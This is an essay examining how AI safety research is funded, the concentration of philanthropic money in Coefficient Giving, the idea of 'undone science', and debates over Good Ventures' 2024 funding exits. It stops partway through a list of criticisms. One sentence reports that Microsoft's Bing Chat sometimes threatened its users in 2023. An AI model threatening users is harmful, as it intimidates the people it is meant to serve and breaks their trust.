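# AI safety questions that frontier developers and major funders may not want answered

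## Who pays for AI safety research, and what undone science means

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Some researchers do laboratory work, such as examining how models arrive at their outputs, testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or training models to refuse dangerous requests. Others work on laws, standards and treaties. The field was tiny until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post that collects older estimates, cites about $9 million of spending in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. Philanthropic funders alone gave around half a billion dollars in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform for public grant proposals.

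Funding for AI safety research comes from three sources. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ their own safety researchers. A few philanthropic funders pay for independent laboratories, training programmes and policy groups. Governments have set up institutes that test models and do some research.

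Some AI safety questions have awkward answers for the people who fund the research. A developer sells the models whose dangers its own staff study, and a foundation that has backed one strategy for ten years may be reluctant to fund research that could show the strategy was a mistake. Critics argue that such questions are underfunded for this reason. Assessing that claim requires some idea of who funds what, and of what it means for a question to go unstudied.

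### The philanthropic funders

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is an adviser and grantmaker with about a dozen causes, including AI. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts Coefficient's total grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and its commitments in August alone came to $352 million. Some commitments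 run for several years, so the money spent in any one year is lower.

Manifund lists the main funders, what each gave in 2025, and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026. The shares below are calculated from those figures and rounded.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
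| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |

"About 70% of the philanthropic money in 2025" is a fair reading of Coefficient's 72% share. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second had shrunk by $12 million in two weeks as Coefficient re-dated or reclassified grants. Replacing the $409 million with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers the share to 69%, and counting only the AI fund lowers it to 67%. Rows also overlap, since some funders give through others. The estimate for 2026 is much less certain. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety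 Funder Bulletin* listed Longview's expected total for the year as $350 million. By November it was $200 million, and that number is based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

A figure of about 60% for Coefficient's share of "external" funding, meaning money from outside the developers, also circulates. It appears in *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page whose table gives 55% for the same share. The page also estimates that Coefficient spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, less than a third of the $168 million that Coefficient reports. The 60% figure is unverified. Coefficient gives no percentage, but its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Coefficient and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field.

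Coefficient Giving's share includes money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that these donors gave over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed that year across all causes. If they also gave a fifth of its AI money, a figure nobody has published, Good Ventures' own share in 2025 was closer to 58%. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's share instead understates Moskovitz's, because he is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which is counted in that fund's row.

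The other funders give much less than Coefficient. Longview advises large donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn funded alone until 2026. Its 2025 round came to about $34 million, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its parent organisation closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns and is not in Manifund's table, made eight grants worth $7 million in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is slightly more than the $157 million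 that all the other funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation, a new funder, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, a frontier developer. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation's 2026 AI safety funding is a guess, but if it is right, the foundation is the second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety that year. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of recipients by November.

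### Developers' own teams, and governments

For in-house research, headcounts have to stand in for budgets. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a census on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 620 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety at organisations active in 2025. Anthropic has 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90, or about 15%. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has 50, or 8%.

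These numbers are uncertain. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool and estimated staff from their websites. The list includes one organisation twice, at 10 people and again at 40. In the comments, an academic objected that the census counts people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety and misses many researchers who do the work without the label. The compiler agreed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the industry's safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds a few hundred people, so the two estimates are roughly similar.

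The 15 percent of people who work at developers probably account for much more than 15 percent of the money. Coefficient's chief executive writes that candidates he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big AI companies. If, for illustration, each of the 90 cost an employer $2 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $180 million, more than the $157 million that Coefficient's technical safety team gave out in 2025. Half the cost per person would bring the total to $90 million, and twice the headcount would bring it to $360 million. Developers are certainly among the largest payers for technical research, but nobody outside them can say with confidence whether they are the largest. Campos and Schiff trace the shift towards industry to the investment boom after ChatGPT, which let the biggest companies outbid everyone else on wages and gave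 their researchers access to models that outsiders lacked.

On this evidence, governments come third, at least for laboratory research. Besides the 50 technical staff in Britain, the census lists 85 people in governance roles at the UK institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government money also mixes with private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million for outside researchers, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. Dividing funding into developer, philanthropic and government shares would mean counting that pool three times or splitting it by amounts the backers have not published.

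### Undone science

Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009), in the sociology paper *Undone Science*, define undone science as research that goes unfunded, unfinished or largely ignored, although social movements or civil society organisations consider it worth doing. They argue that because modern research is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, the knowledge produced tends to rest on the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups. They add that "it is only a tendency", because funders differ, elites disagree with one another, scientists have some independence, and a few projects need no grant.

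One of their four cases concerns people who live beside oil refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California. Residents suspected that emissions were making them ill, but little research existed that could tell them. Starting in the mid-1990s, activists used cheap devices called buckets to sample the air for a few minutes at a time, typically when a plant was flaring gas or had just had an accident. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality collected air for twenty-four hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. In 2001 activists announced that a sample near one refinery held 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State officials answered that a few minutes of air could not be compared with a limit on averages. The bucket results prompted Shell to begin its own extensive monitoring programme in the town of Norco in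 2002. But that programme also measured long-term averages, so it produced more data without answering the residents' question about what short spikes of pollution do to people.

The officials followed the official method, which did not cover the question, so nobody needs to have hidden anything. That makes the case more useful for thinking about AI than a case of suppression would be, because it shows how a large, well-meant research effort can still leave a particular question unstudied. But Frickel and colleagues worked from interviews and fieldwork, three of their cases come from environmental and health science, and they state that they cannot settle whether the pattern holds in other fields.

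The definition also includes a judgement, because somebody always has to argue that the missing study was worth doing. Frickel and colleagues borrow the sociologist Matthias Gross's distinction between known gaps that people consider worth filling and knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. They point out that a social movement can see a gap as the first kind while a research community sees the same gap as the second. The term also tends to imply a cause. The short definition names none, but Frickel and colleagues also write of the "systematic nonproduction of knowledge" among governments, industries and social movements. A later definition, quoted in *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, likewise refers to a "systematic absence of research", found by groups that set out to document the risks of a technology. "Systematic"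 suggests that the gap is no accident, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Three claims that people run together

A complaint about undone science in AI usually contains three separate claims:

- The question is neglected, meaning that few people have worked on it and little money has gone to it.
- The question is unwelcome, meaning that an honest answer could cost a developer or funder money, standing or its strategy.
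- The question is neglected because it is unwelcome.

The accusation is that a question is neglected because its answer would be unwelcome, and this does not follow from the question being both neglected and unwelcome. In an invented example, a developer sells a model that drafts radiology reports, and hundreds of hospitals use it. A professor wonders whether radiologists who rely on it for ten years lose the ability to spot tumours unaided. Nobody has published a study, and a bad answer would lose the developer a lot of contracts, so the question is both neglected and unwelcome. However, the hospitals have had the model for only two years, and none of them tested its radiologists' unaided reading before installing it. A public research council has offered money for the study three years running and has received no workable proposal. The study would still be missing if a charity with no interest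 in revenue bought the developer.

If the hospitals had run those tests and a university team had asked to use them, but the developer's contract forbade it, the accusation would be true. An outsider who knows only that there is no paper and that the company is nervous couldn't tell the two cases apart.

A powerful party's interests don't always determine whether research gets done. Mainstream medicine neglected rare diseases for a long time, as *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* recounts, although no powerful party stood to lose from a cure. That article lists unprofitability and excessive cost among the ordinary reasons why research does not happen. Tobacco companies had good reason to dislike studies of smoking and cancer, but scientists did them anyway. A gap in research can also have more than one cause. For example, a developer's interest might explain a third of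 it and a shortage of trained people the rest.

Showing that a question is neglected requires counts of grants, papers or staff, compared with those for a similar question. Showing that it is unwelcome requires an argument about who would lose from which answer, since a developer that expects good news has reason to pay for the study. Showing that it is neglected because it is unwelcome requires a further comparison, such as similar questions that threaten no one and attract more money, proposals that a funder turned down on grounds it did not apply elsewhere, or researchers who changed course after a warning. Concentrated funding is relevant only to this last claim. When one adviser accounts for around 70% of philanthropic grants, and a typical grant there needs the active approval of one person besides the investigator, a preference held by a few people can affect most of the independent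 field. A variety of funders keeps undone science "only a tendency", and there is little variety here. It is therefore possible that funders' preferences cause the neglect, but concentrated funding does not show that they do.

Five questions come up again and again in arguments about what the field leaves out:

- Do developers that present themselves as safety-focused speed up the race, the competition between developers that rewards speed at the expense of caution?
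- Does preference-based training, in which a model learns to produce the outputs people prefer, mainly make models more capable and easier to sell?
- Who outside the developers assesses their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them?
- Who works out how a deliberate pause in frontier development would operate, including how the parties would check on one another?
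- Do the large funders pay for tests of the assumptions behind their own strategies?

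## Three explanations of why a question goes unstudied

If a count of grants, papers and staff shows that one of these five questions is neglected, there are three common explanations. The interest explanation is that the people who control money, jobs and access to models avoid questions that could hurt them. The merit explanation is that good proposals are rare and funders have too few staff to find or judge them. The shared-belief explanation is that funders, developers and researchers come from one community and overlook the same things. More than one can be true of the same gap, but they imply different behaviour by other funders and different reactions from insiders, so evidence can favour one over another.

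### Interest

The interest explanation has four premises:

- An honest answer would cost some party money, standing or its strategy.
- That party controls something researchers need, such as grants, jobs, data or access to models.
- Researchers who take up the question lose some of it, or expect to.
- Nobody else supplies enough to make up the loss.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue for the second premise. They are responding to politicians, investors and academics who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. They object that the companies facing regulation produce or fund much of the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top twenty organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier study they cite found that a large majority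 of computer science academics had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

Companies also decide what outsiders find out. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that led to them, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. A company may even have reason not to investigate its own problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that takes this advice seriously will avoid writing studies that could be used against it.

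Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should start by making developers produce evidence, and they list fifteen ways to do it, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, none fully required developers to have independent third parties assess their models' risks.

A question can go unstudied without anyone acting in bad faith. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company chooses from a varied pool of scientists, funding those whose views and methods already suit it, and does not interfere with their work. In one of the paper's cases, drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective. Those researchers often became prominent because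 of the funding, and their methods spread. A company can also fund sound research on a related question, as Coca-Cola did with exercise and obesity. By analogy, a developer could fund excellent work on how criminals misuse models but none on the effects of its own release schedule.

Researchers may also drop a question before any funder sees it. Frickel and colleagues report interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they would not do. Formal rules explained some of these decisions, but more often the researchers had learned an unwritten limit by watching a colleague get into trouble. Alcohol researchers, for example, avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation because they expected an outcry from people committed to abstinence. The interviewers chose fields to find a range of experiences, so the study doesn't show how common this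 is. The pressure came mostly from activists and the public, but the same process could work with funders. An applicant who guesses that a foundation dislikes a topic will write a different proposal, so no rejection letter will exist as evidence.

The interest explanation is well supported for developers, who sell the product. It is much less clear what philanthropic funders would lose, since Coefficient Giving, for example, sells no models. Critics point to its ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. The same article quotes Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, who says that Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".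 Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet on AI, so its money did not prevent this criticism from being published. The ties give Coefficient's staff a possible motive, but they don't show that anyone turned down a proposal because of it.

Coefficient's best reply is that it pays people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, give two examples. Groups it had funded produced both a paper finding that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and a RAND paper finding that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. These examples carry some weight, since a low estimate of the biological risk weakens part of the case for Coefficient's spending. But it is easier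 for a funder to pay for a second opinion on the size of a danger than to pay someone to find out whether its past grants made the danger worse.

### Merit and capacity

Funders' own explanation starts with a shortage of staff. Before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, a forum user complained that it funded surprisingly little technical work and perhaps had one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, agreed in a reply that for a year or two its technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He also said that when the staff looked into what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent grants were ready to fund.

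Favaloro was describing two shortages that need different remedies. More grantmakers would clear a backlog of good proposals, but if there are hardly any good proposals, more grantmakers will help only if they create some. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) connects the two shortages. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. His team now puts more effort into choosing a gap to fill, recruiting a founder and helping to set up the organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and the team closed one of its calls for proposals to make room.

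*What's wrong with grantmaking*, a forum post, notes that under the usual system an applicant has to diagnose what the field lacks, design a project and nominate themselves to run it. Somebody who can see that a question matters may lack the skills to study it, or may not want to spend three years on it. The question then goes unstudied even though nobody opposed it.

Muehlhauser's list of projects that he wants to fund but can't yet includes a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for checking that parties keep an agreement, and more specialised third-party auditors. These overlap with two of the five questions, who assesses developers' safety frameworks and how a pause would work. A funder trying to shield developers would be unlikely to publicly seek people to grade them. But publishing a list takes little commitment, and grants would be better evidence.

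This explanation assumes that funders hold every proposal to the same standard, and that the shortage of staff and founders affects the unwelcome questions more than others, for reasons unrelated to who would dislike the answer. The second assumption is the one that needs defending. A shortage of grantmakers explains why Coefficient gives away less than it could, but if it affected every subject equally, it wouldn't explain why one subject gets so much less than another.

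Staff shortages and the difficulty of the research can plausibly explain why some questions go unstudied, even if nobody is avoiding the answers. Coefficient can renew some existing grants very quickly, while a new organisation needs months of attention. This favours questions that already have organisations working on them, so a question that missed out five years ago will tend to keep missing out. Other questions are harder to study. Casper and colleagues compare a language model's open prejudice, which is easy to spot and train away, with the subtler associations that remain afterwards. Researchers could get to the subtler ones late for that reason alone.

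Other people in the field doubt that the shortage is as bad as Muehlhauser says. One commenter guessed that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which doesn't sound unmanageable. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could work in the field if funded was more relevant. That is a fair point, but nobody knows that number.

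The blogger Scott Alexander objected more sharply, naming five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, including the evaluators METR and Apollo. He also cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary grant recommenders (sometimes including him) investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if they do it badly, their fund is doing harm and should stop.

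Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can be short of money for several reasons. Some want to rely less on Coefficient. Some recently got a grant and have since found uses for more money. Others are waiting in the queue, and some could do good with the money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires. He also knew things about a few of the fund's grantees that made him pessimistic about them.

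The reasons about queues and timing are consistent with a staff shortage. The bar is harder to assess from outside. Estimating how much good a project does per dollar requires a view about which strategies work, and a grantmaker who thinks cooperating with developers is the best strategy will, in good faith, score a critic of that strategy lower. Outsiders also can't check the private information. So "below the bar" could reflect the proposal's quality or the grantmaker's beliefs that the applicant was proposing to test.

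### Shared belief

Frickel and colleagues describe a British breast cancer charity whose supporters raised money for genetic research, though very few wanted a say in what scientists studied. "I don't think laypeople can make a significant contribution to what we should study," one told an interviewer. Only a smaller group of advocates on the margins of the movement thought research on environmental causes was being left undone. The charity's supporters had nothing to gain from ignorance about pollution and cancer. They trusted the scientists, who were working on genes.

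A similar argument about AI safety is that funders, developers and independent researchers agree about what is worth studying because they know each other, read the same things and start from similar assumptions. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a 2026 conference in San Francisco on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Many of the organisations that monitor Anthropic employ people with a similar outlook. Coefficient, whose predecessor was one of the movement's main institutions, has asked new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

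If the other four companies together had fewer than 15 people at the conference, "one community" describes Anthropic and its philanthropic neighbours much better than it describes OpenAI or Google. For the industry as a whole, a different shared outlook may matter more. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Birhane and others of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The values invoked in those papers were overwhelmingly about how well systems perform, and user rights and ethical principles came up far less often. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) similarly found that papers funded by large technology companies were more inward-looking in what they cited.

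People outside the safety community sometimes feel excluded from it. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, one participant suspected "some prejudice" among safety researchers, who tend to think that little good work has come from traditional academia. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a professor with a good question and the wrong background would have trouble getting a hearing, whatever the question was about.

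Shared beliefs can lead to neglect without any developer's involvement. Berger and Oehlsen write that it is very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. They also say they are typically sceptical of regulation that they don't expect to reduce the worst risks. Someone who holds the first belief could easily conclude that planning a pause is a poor use of money, since a pause might end that lead. The belief may also be true, in which case the low priority is correct and the merit explanation applies.

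Insiders argue about these questions constantly, so the premise that they overlook them is the easiest to dispute. Under Muehlhauser's hiring post for Coefficient, for example, a commenter called the funder's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

The best answer is that people can know about a question and still not think it worth studying. They may believe that the answer is obvious, that no method could settle it, or that the argument is old and bores everybody. "Overlook" is then too strong a word, and the claim becomes that insiders give the question too low a priority and agree with each other too much to notice. That version is more plausible but harder to test, because the evidence for it is mostly the low spending it is supposed to explain.

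Belief and interest can also be hard to separate. In industrial selection, a company funds only scientists whose honest views suit it. The scientists are sincere, but the company's interest is the reason their views are so common in the field. A grantmaker's sincerity is therefore only weak evidence that interest did not influence which questions it funds.

### What each explanation predicts

To illustrate the differences, suppose a team asks Coefficient for $600,000 to estimate how much the founding of a safety-focused developer sped up its rivals, and Coefficient says no.

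If Coefficient refused the proposal because the answer might embarrass it or its friends, the proposal should do better with a funder that has different friends, as Frickel and colleagues' point about varied funders implies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious candidate. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, include speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees with the power to veto AI projects, all of which would be costly for developers.

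If Coefficient refused because the proposal was weak, other funders should refuse it too, and for similar reasons. Reviewers might all point out that the team has no way to estimate what the rivals would have done otherwise. A better-designed version should then get funding from Coefficient or someone else. If Coefficient refused because its staff lacked time, the proposal should get funded once Coefficient has hired more people.

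If shared belief was the cause, insiders at every funder should be more puzzled than alarmed by the proposal, and ask why anyone needs a study of something everyone has already argued about. An economist who studies how new firms change an industry would consider it a normal research question. Signs of alarm might include the involvement of lawyers, a request to see the draft before publication, or a sudden loss of access to models.

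Real cases will be harder to classify. If Coefficient refused to fund a project and the Survival and Flourishing Fund then funded it, that would fit the interest explanation, but it would also fit Muehlhauser's doubt about whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choice.

A refusal by both is even harder to interpret. Alexander describes the fund's recommenders as people who "have been in the community a while". They may have different donors from Coefficient's staff, but they share much the same background, so a researcher refused by both can't tell whether the proposal was weak or the reviewers shared a belief that led them to reject it. To find out, the researcher would have to send the proposal to somebody outside the community, such as a government research council or a foundation with its own scientific reviewers.

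Universities could in principle study the question. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges them to take on work that doesn't appeal to shareholders, but it also reports that private investment is already affecting what safety researchers investigate and that 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. An economist could probably do the study in the invented proposal with public data and a few assistants. A study that needed to look inside a model would be harder to do with those resources.

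Funders publish the grants they make but rarely the ones they refuse, so outsiders can usually see only whether a project exists. Even a refusal letter is unlikely to give the real reason if that reason is embarrassing. Changes over time are easier to observe. Coefficient expects its 2026 commitments to be several times those of 2024. If staff and money were the main constraint, the unwelcome questions should receive roughly their share of the increase.

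The facts that would help most to tell the explanations apart are these:

- Whether Coefficient or its main donor has refused or ended grants on grounds that it did not apply to similar work, and whether another funder then paid.
- Whether developers have held back findings, attached conditions to publication, or cut off access for outsiders whose results they disliked.
- How much money and how many people each of the five questions attracts, compared with an equally difficult question whose answer threatens nobody.
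- Whether the scorecard, the verification technology and the additional auditors that Muehlhauser wants have appeared, and who is paying for them.
- Whether people outside the community asked any of the five questions first, and whether insiders responded with puzzlement or with pressure.

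## How funders' preferences affect which questions get money

Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, has ended some grants for reasons other than the quality of the work, as he has acknowledged. In 2024 it stopped funding several subjects, and he wrote afterwards that he would rather forgo potential value than stay responsible for a community he no longer wanted to support. None of the dropped subjects that anyone has named is among the five questions. But the interest explanation depends on a donor being able to drop good work for his own reasons, and Moskovitz can, as any donor can. How much that matters depends on how proposals become grants.

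### From first contact to payment

A hypothetical team wants $600,000 to estimate how much the founding of a safety-focused developer sped up its rivals. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, and the team could fail at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | How the team could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest | An investigator at Coefficient spots a possible grantee, talks to them and sends senior staff a short write-up | No investigator is looking for economists, or a senior colleague is not interested |
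| Investigation | One to three months, and about 20 hours of the applicant's time | The investigator doubts the method or runs out of time |
| Conditional approval | The investigator's manager and senior leadership decide, often within two weeks | Leaders doubt the value of the answer, or dislike the trouble it would bring |
| Formal approval | Good Ventures or another funding partner does legal checks and makes the final decision | Almost nobody fails here |
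| Follow-up and renewal | The investigator checks in, often every six months, and investigates again before any renewal | Coefficient or its donor has lost interest in the subject |

Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves and hold open calls only occasionally. According to a listing on Granted AI, a site that collects funding opportunities, Coefficient says it has funded about 1–2% of the unsolicited proposals it received. Unsolicited proposals are therefore unlikely to be funded whatever their topic, and the low rate alone is not evidence of bias. But it does mean that what gets funded depends far more on the subjects Coefficient's staff look for than on the subjects applicants propose.

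Concerns about reputation can affect the middle stages of grantmaking. Coefficient Giving says its communications team advises grantmakers on the risks of potential grants. This is to be expected of a funder that size, and many of the risks presumably have nothing to do with AI developers. But a communications officer would probably flag a study that might conclude that a well-connected company had made the world more dangerous.

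Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures and its other funding partners pay over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants, and that in most of the exceptions the recipient asked to cancel or postpone. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* adds that if a partner refuses, there is almost always another way to fund the grant.

Staff probably know what Good Ventures will accept and don't send it anything else, which would still give it a real say in what gets funded. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz never hired foundation staff of their own and instead helped to create the project that became Coefficient. In an older account of its process, Open Philanthropy expected at least 90% of a programme officer's grants to be ones that Holden Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Officers could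 spend up to 10% without meeting that test, subject to some basic checks. This gave them a lot of room, since neither leader had to be persuaded of each grant, but ideas that Tuna could not easily imagine supporting had to fit within the 10%.

Funders also judge many applications informally. The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had spent five years helping American counties award federal money for homelessness services. A panel scored every application against a published rubric, with up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He found nothing similar for most AI governance grants at the five largest institutional funders. He sent all five his criticism before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections affected his main point.

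He has a grievance, since he also complained that his donors never told him what results they expected for their money, but his argument is still good. A funder with a rubric could still give studies of the race zero points, but critics could read the score and dispute it. Without a rubric, the hypothetical team would never learn whether its method or its subject was the problem, and the investigator might not be sure either.

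### Good Ventures leaves some subjects

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, announced in 2024 that Good Ventures would exit "a handful of sub-causes" and did not plan to enter new ones soon. The exits came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the decision, estimated that grantmaking at about $600 million a year, which would make the exits worth at most about $30 million. The seven smaller funders in Manifund's table gave roughly that much to AI safety in 2025, although the exits also covered other causes, such as animal welfare.

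Berger gave one example of a subject his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund: whether digital minds could matter morally. Forum users added wild animals and invertebrates, and several asked for a full list, which the announcement did not include. Berger apologised to the grantees who lost money. He wrote that his staff would set a higher bar for any grant that could take up much of Good Ventures' limited time, and that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk".

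Good Ventures said its leaders had limited time and energy and wanted to focus on fewer strategies that they believed in more. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and were worried about their public reputation.

Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer for him than money. He didn't want to discover again that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He wrote that he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community by default, and that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He said the exits were in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. One forum user, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought that people were calling a moral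 disagreement a worry about reputation, and that Moskovitz didn't want to be responsible for views he found abhorrent.

Moskovitz's own account includes both reputation and values, which are hard to separate here. Which came first may not matter much for the funding of unwelcome questions, because the donor overrode advisers whose job was to judge the work, for reasons that the applicants could not have addressed by writing a better proposal.

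Habryka also argued that Good Ventures had done more than stop funding certain subjects. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. He said Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, even for AI safety work, because of the ideas and people it was associated with, and he called this a blacklist. Moskovitz did not really dispute that. He answered that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed "broad strokes" to get out of the areas that were causing trouble.

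A donor's rule about whom to fund can also reduce the number of people studying a question, whatever the donor thinks of the question. Habryka, for instance, believes that Anthropic's effect on the world falls far short of what he wants. If people in his circle are more likely than others to want research on that effect, excluding them would reduce the research, even if nobody at Good Ventures had considered it. No one has published a count that would show whether this happened.

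Someone suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker, so that others would be responsible for controversial choices. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team talked him out of it, saying critics would hold him responsible anyway. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco associate him with a controversial district attorney because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported the man. Moskovitz had not voted for him. If donors are blamed for what their grantees later do, then giving through an intermediary protects unwelcome questions less than one might hope.

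The preference also affected people who had not lost a grant. Habryka told Moskovitz that people at Open Philanthropy had become more cautious. Moskovitz, who doesn't work in its office, accepted that Habryka probably knew their feelings better than he did, and that his own decisions had therefore had "a chilling effect". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely make such admissions, and this one is better evidence of self-censorship than a refused applicant's suspicions would be, though Moskovitz was relying on a critic's description.

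Good Ventures has since lifted some of its limits. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral status of digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on long-run strategy, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because by then it was working more with other donors. In his 2025 letter, Berger wrote that the money Coefficient Giving directed from those donors had more than doubled in a year. Researchers working on subjects that Good Ventures dislikes can therefore seek funding from other donors, but those donors still supplied only about a fifth of the total.

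### Habryka's charges and Muehlhauser's reply

In a long comment after the withdrawal, Habryka made a more general case against Open Philanthropy. He began by warning that speculating about deceptive public relations, as he was doing, is hard and tends to make people paranoid. He felt quite confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects with clearer evidence.

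His main charges were these:

- Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Habryka added that he did not put this down to conflicts of interest.
- Grantees had to be people who would not embarrass the funder or say strange things in public. Nobody would tell them so. Their money would shrink until they took the hint.
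- Hardly anyone who had shaped the early field could still get a grant for the work they thought most important. He listed more than a dozen people and organisations, and marked several as guesses.

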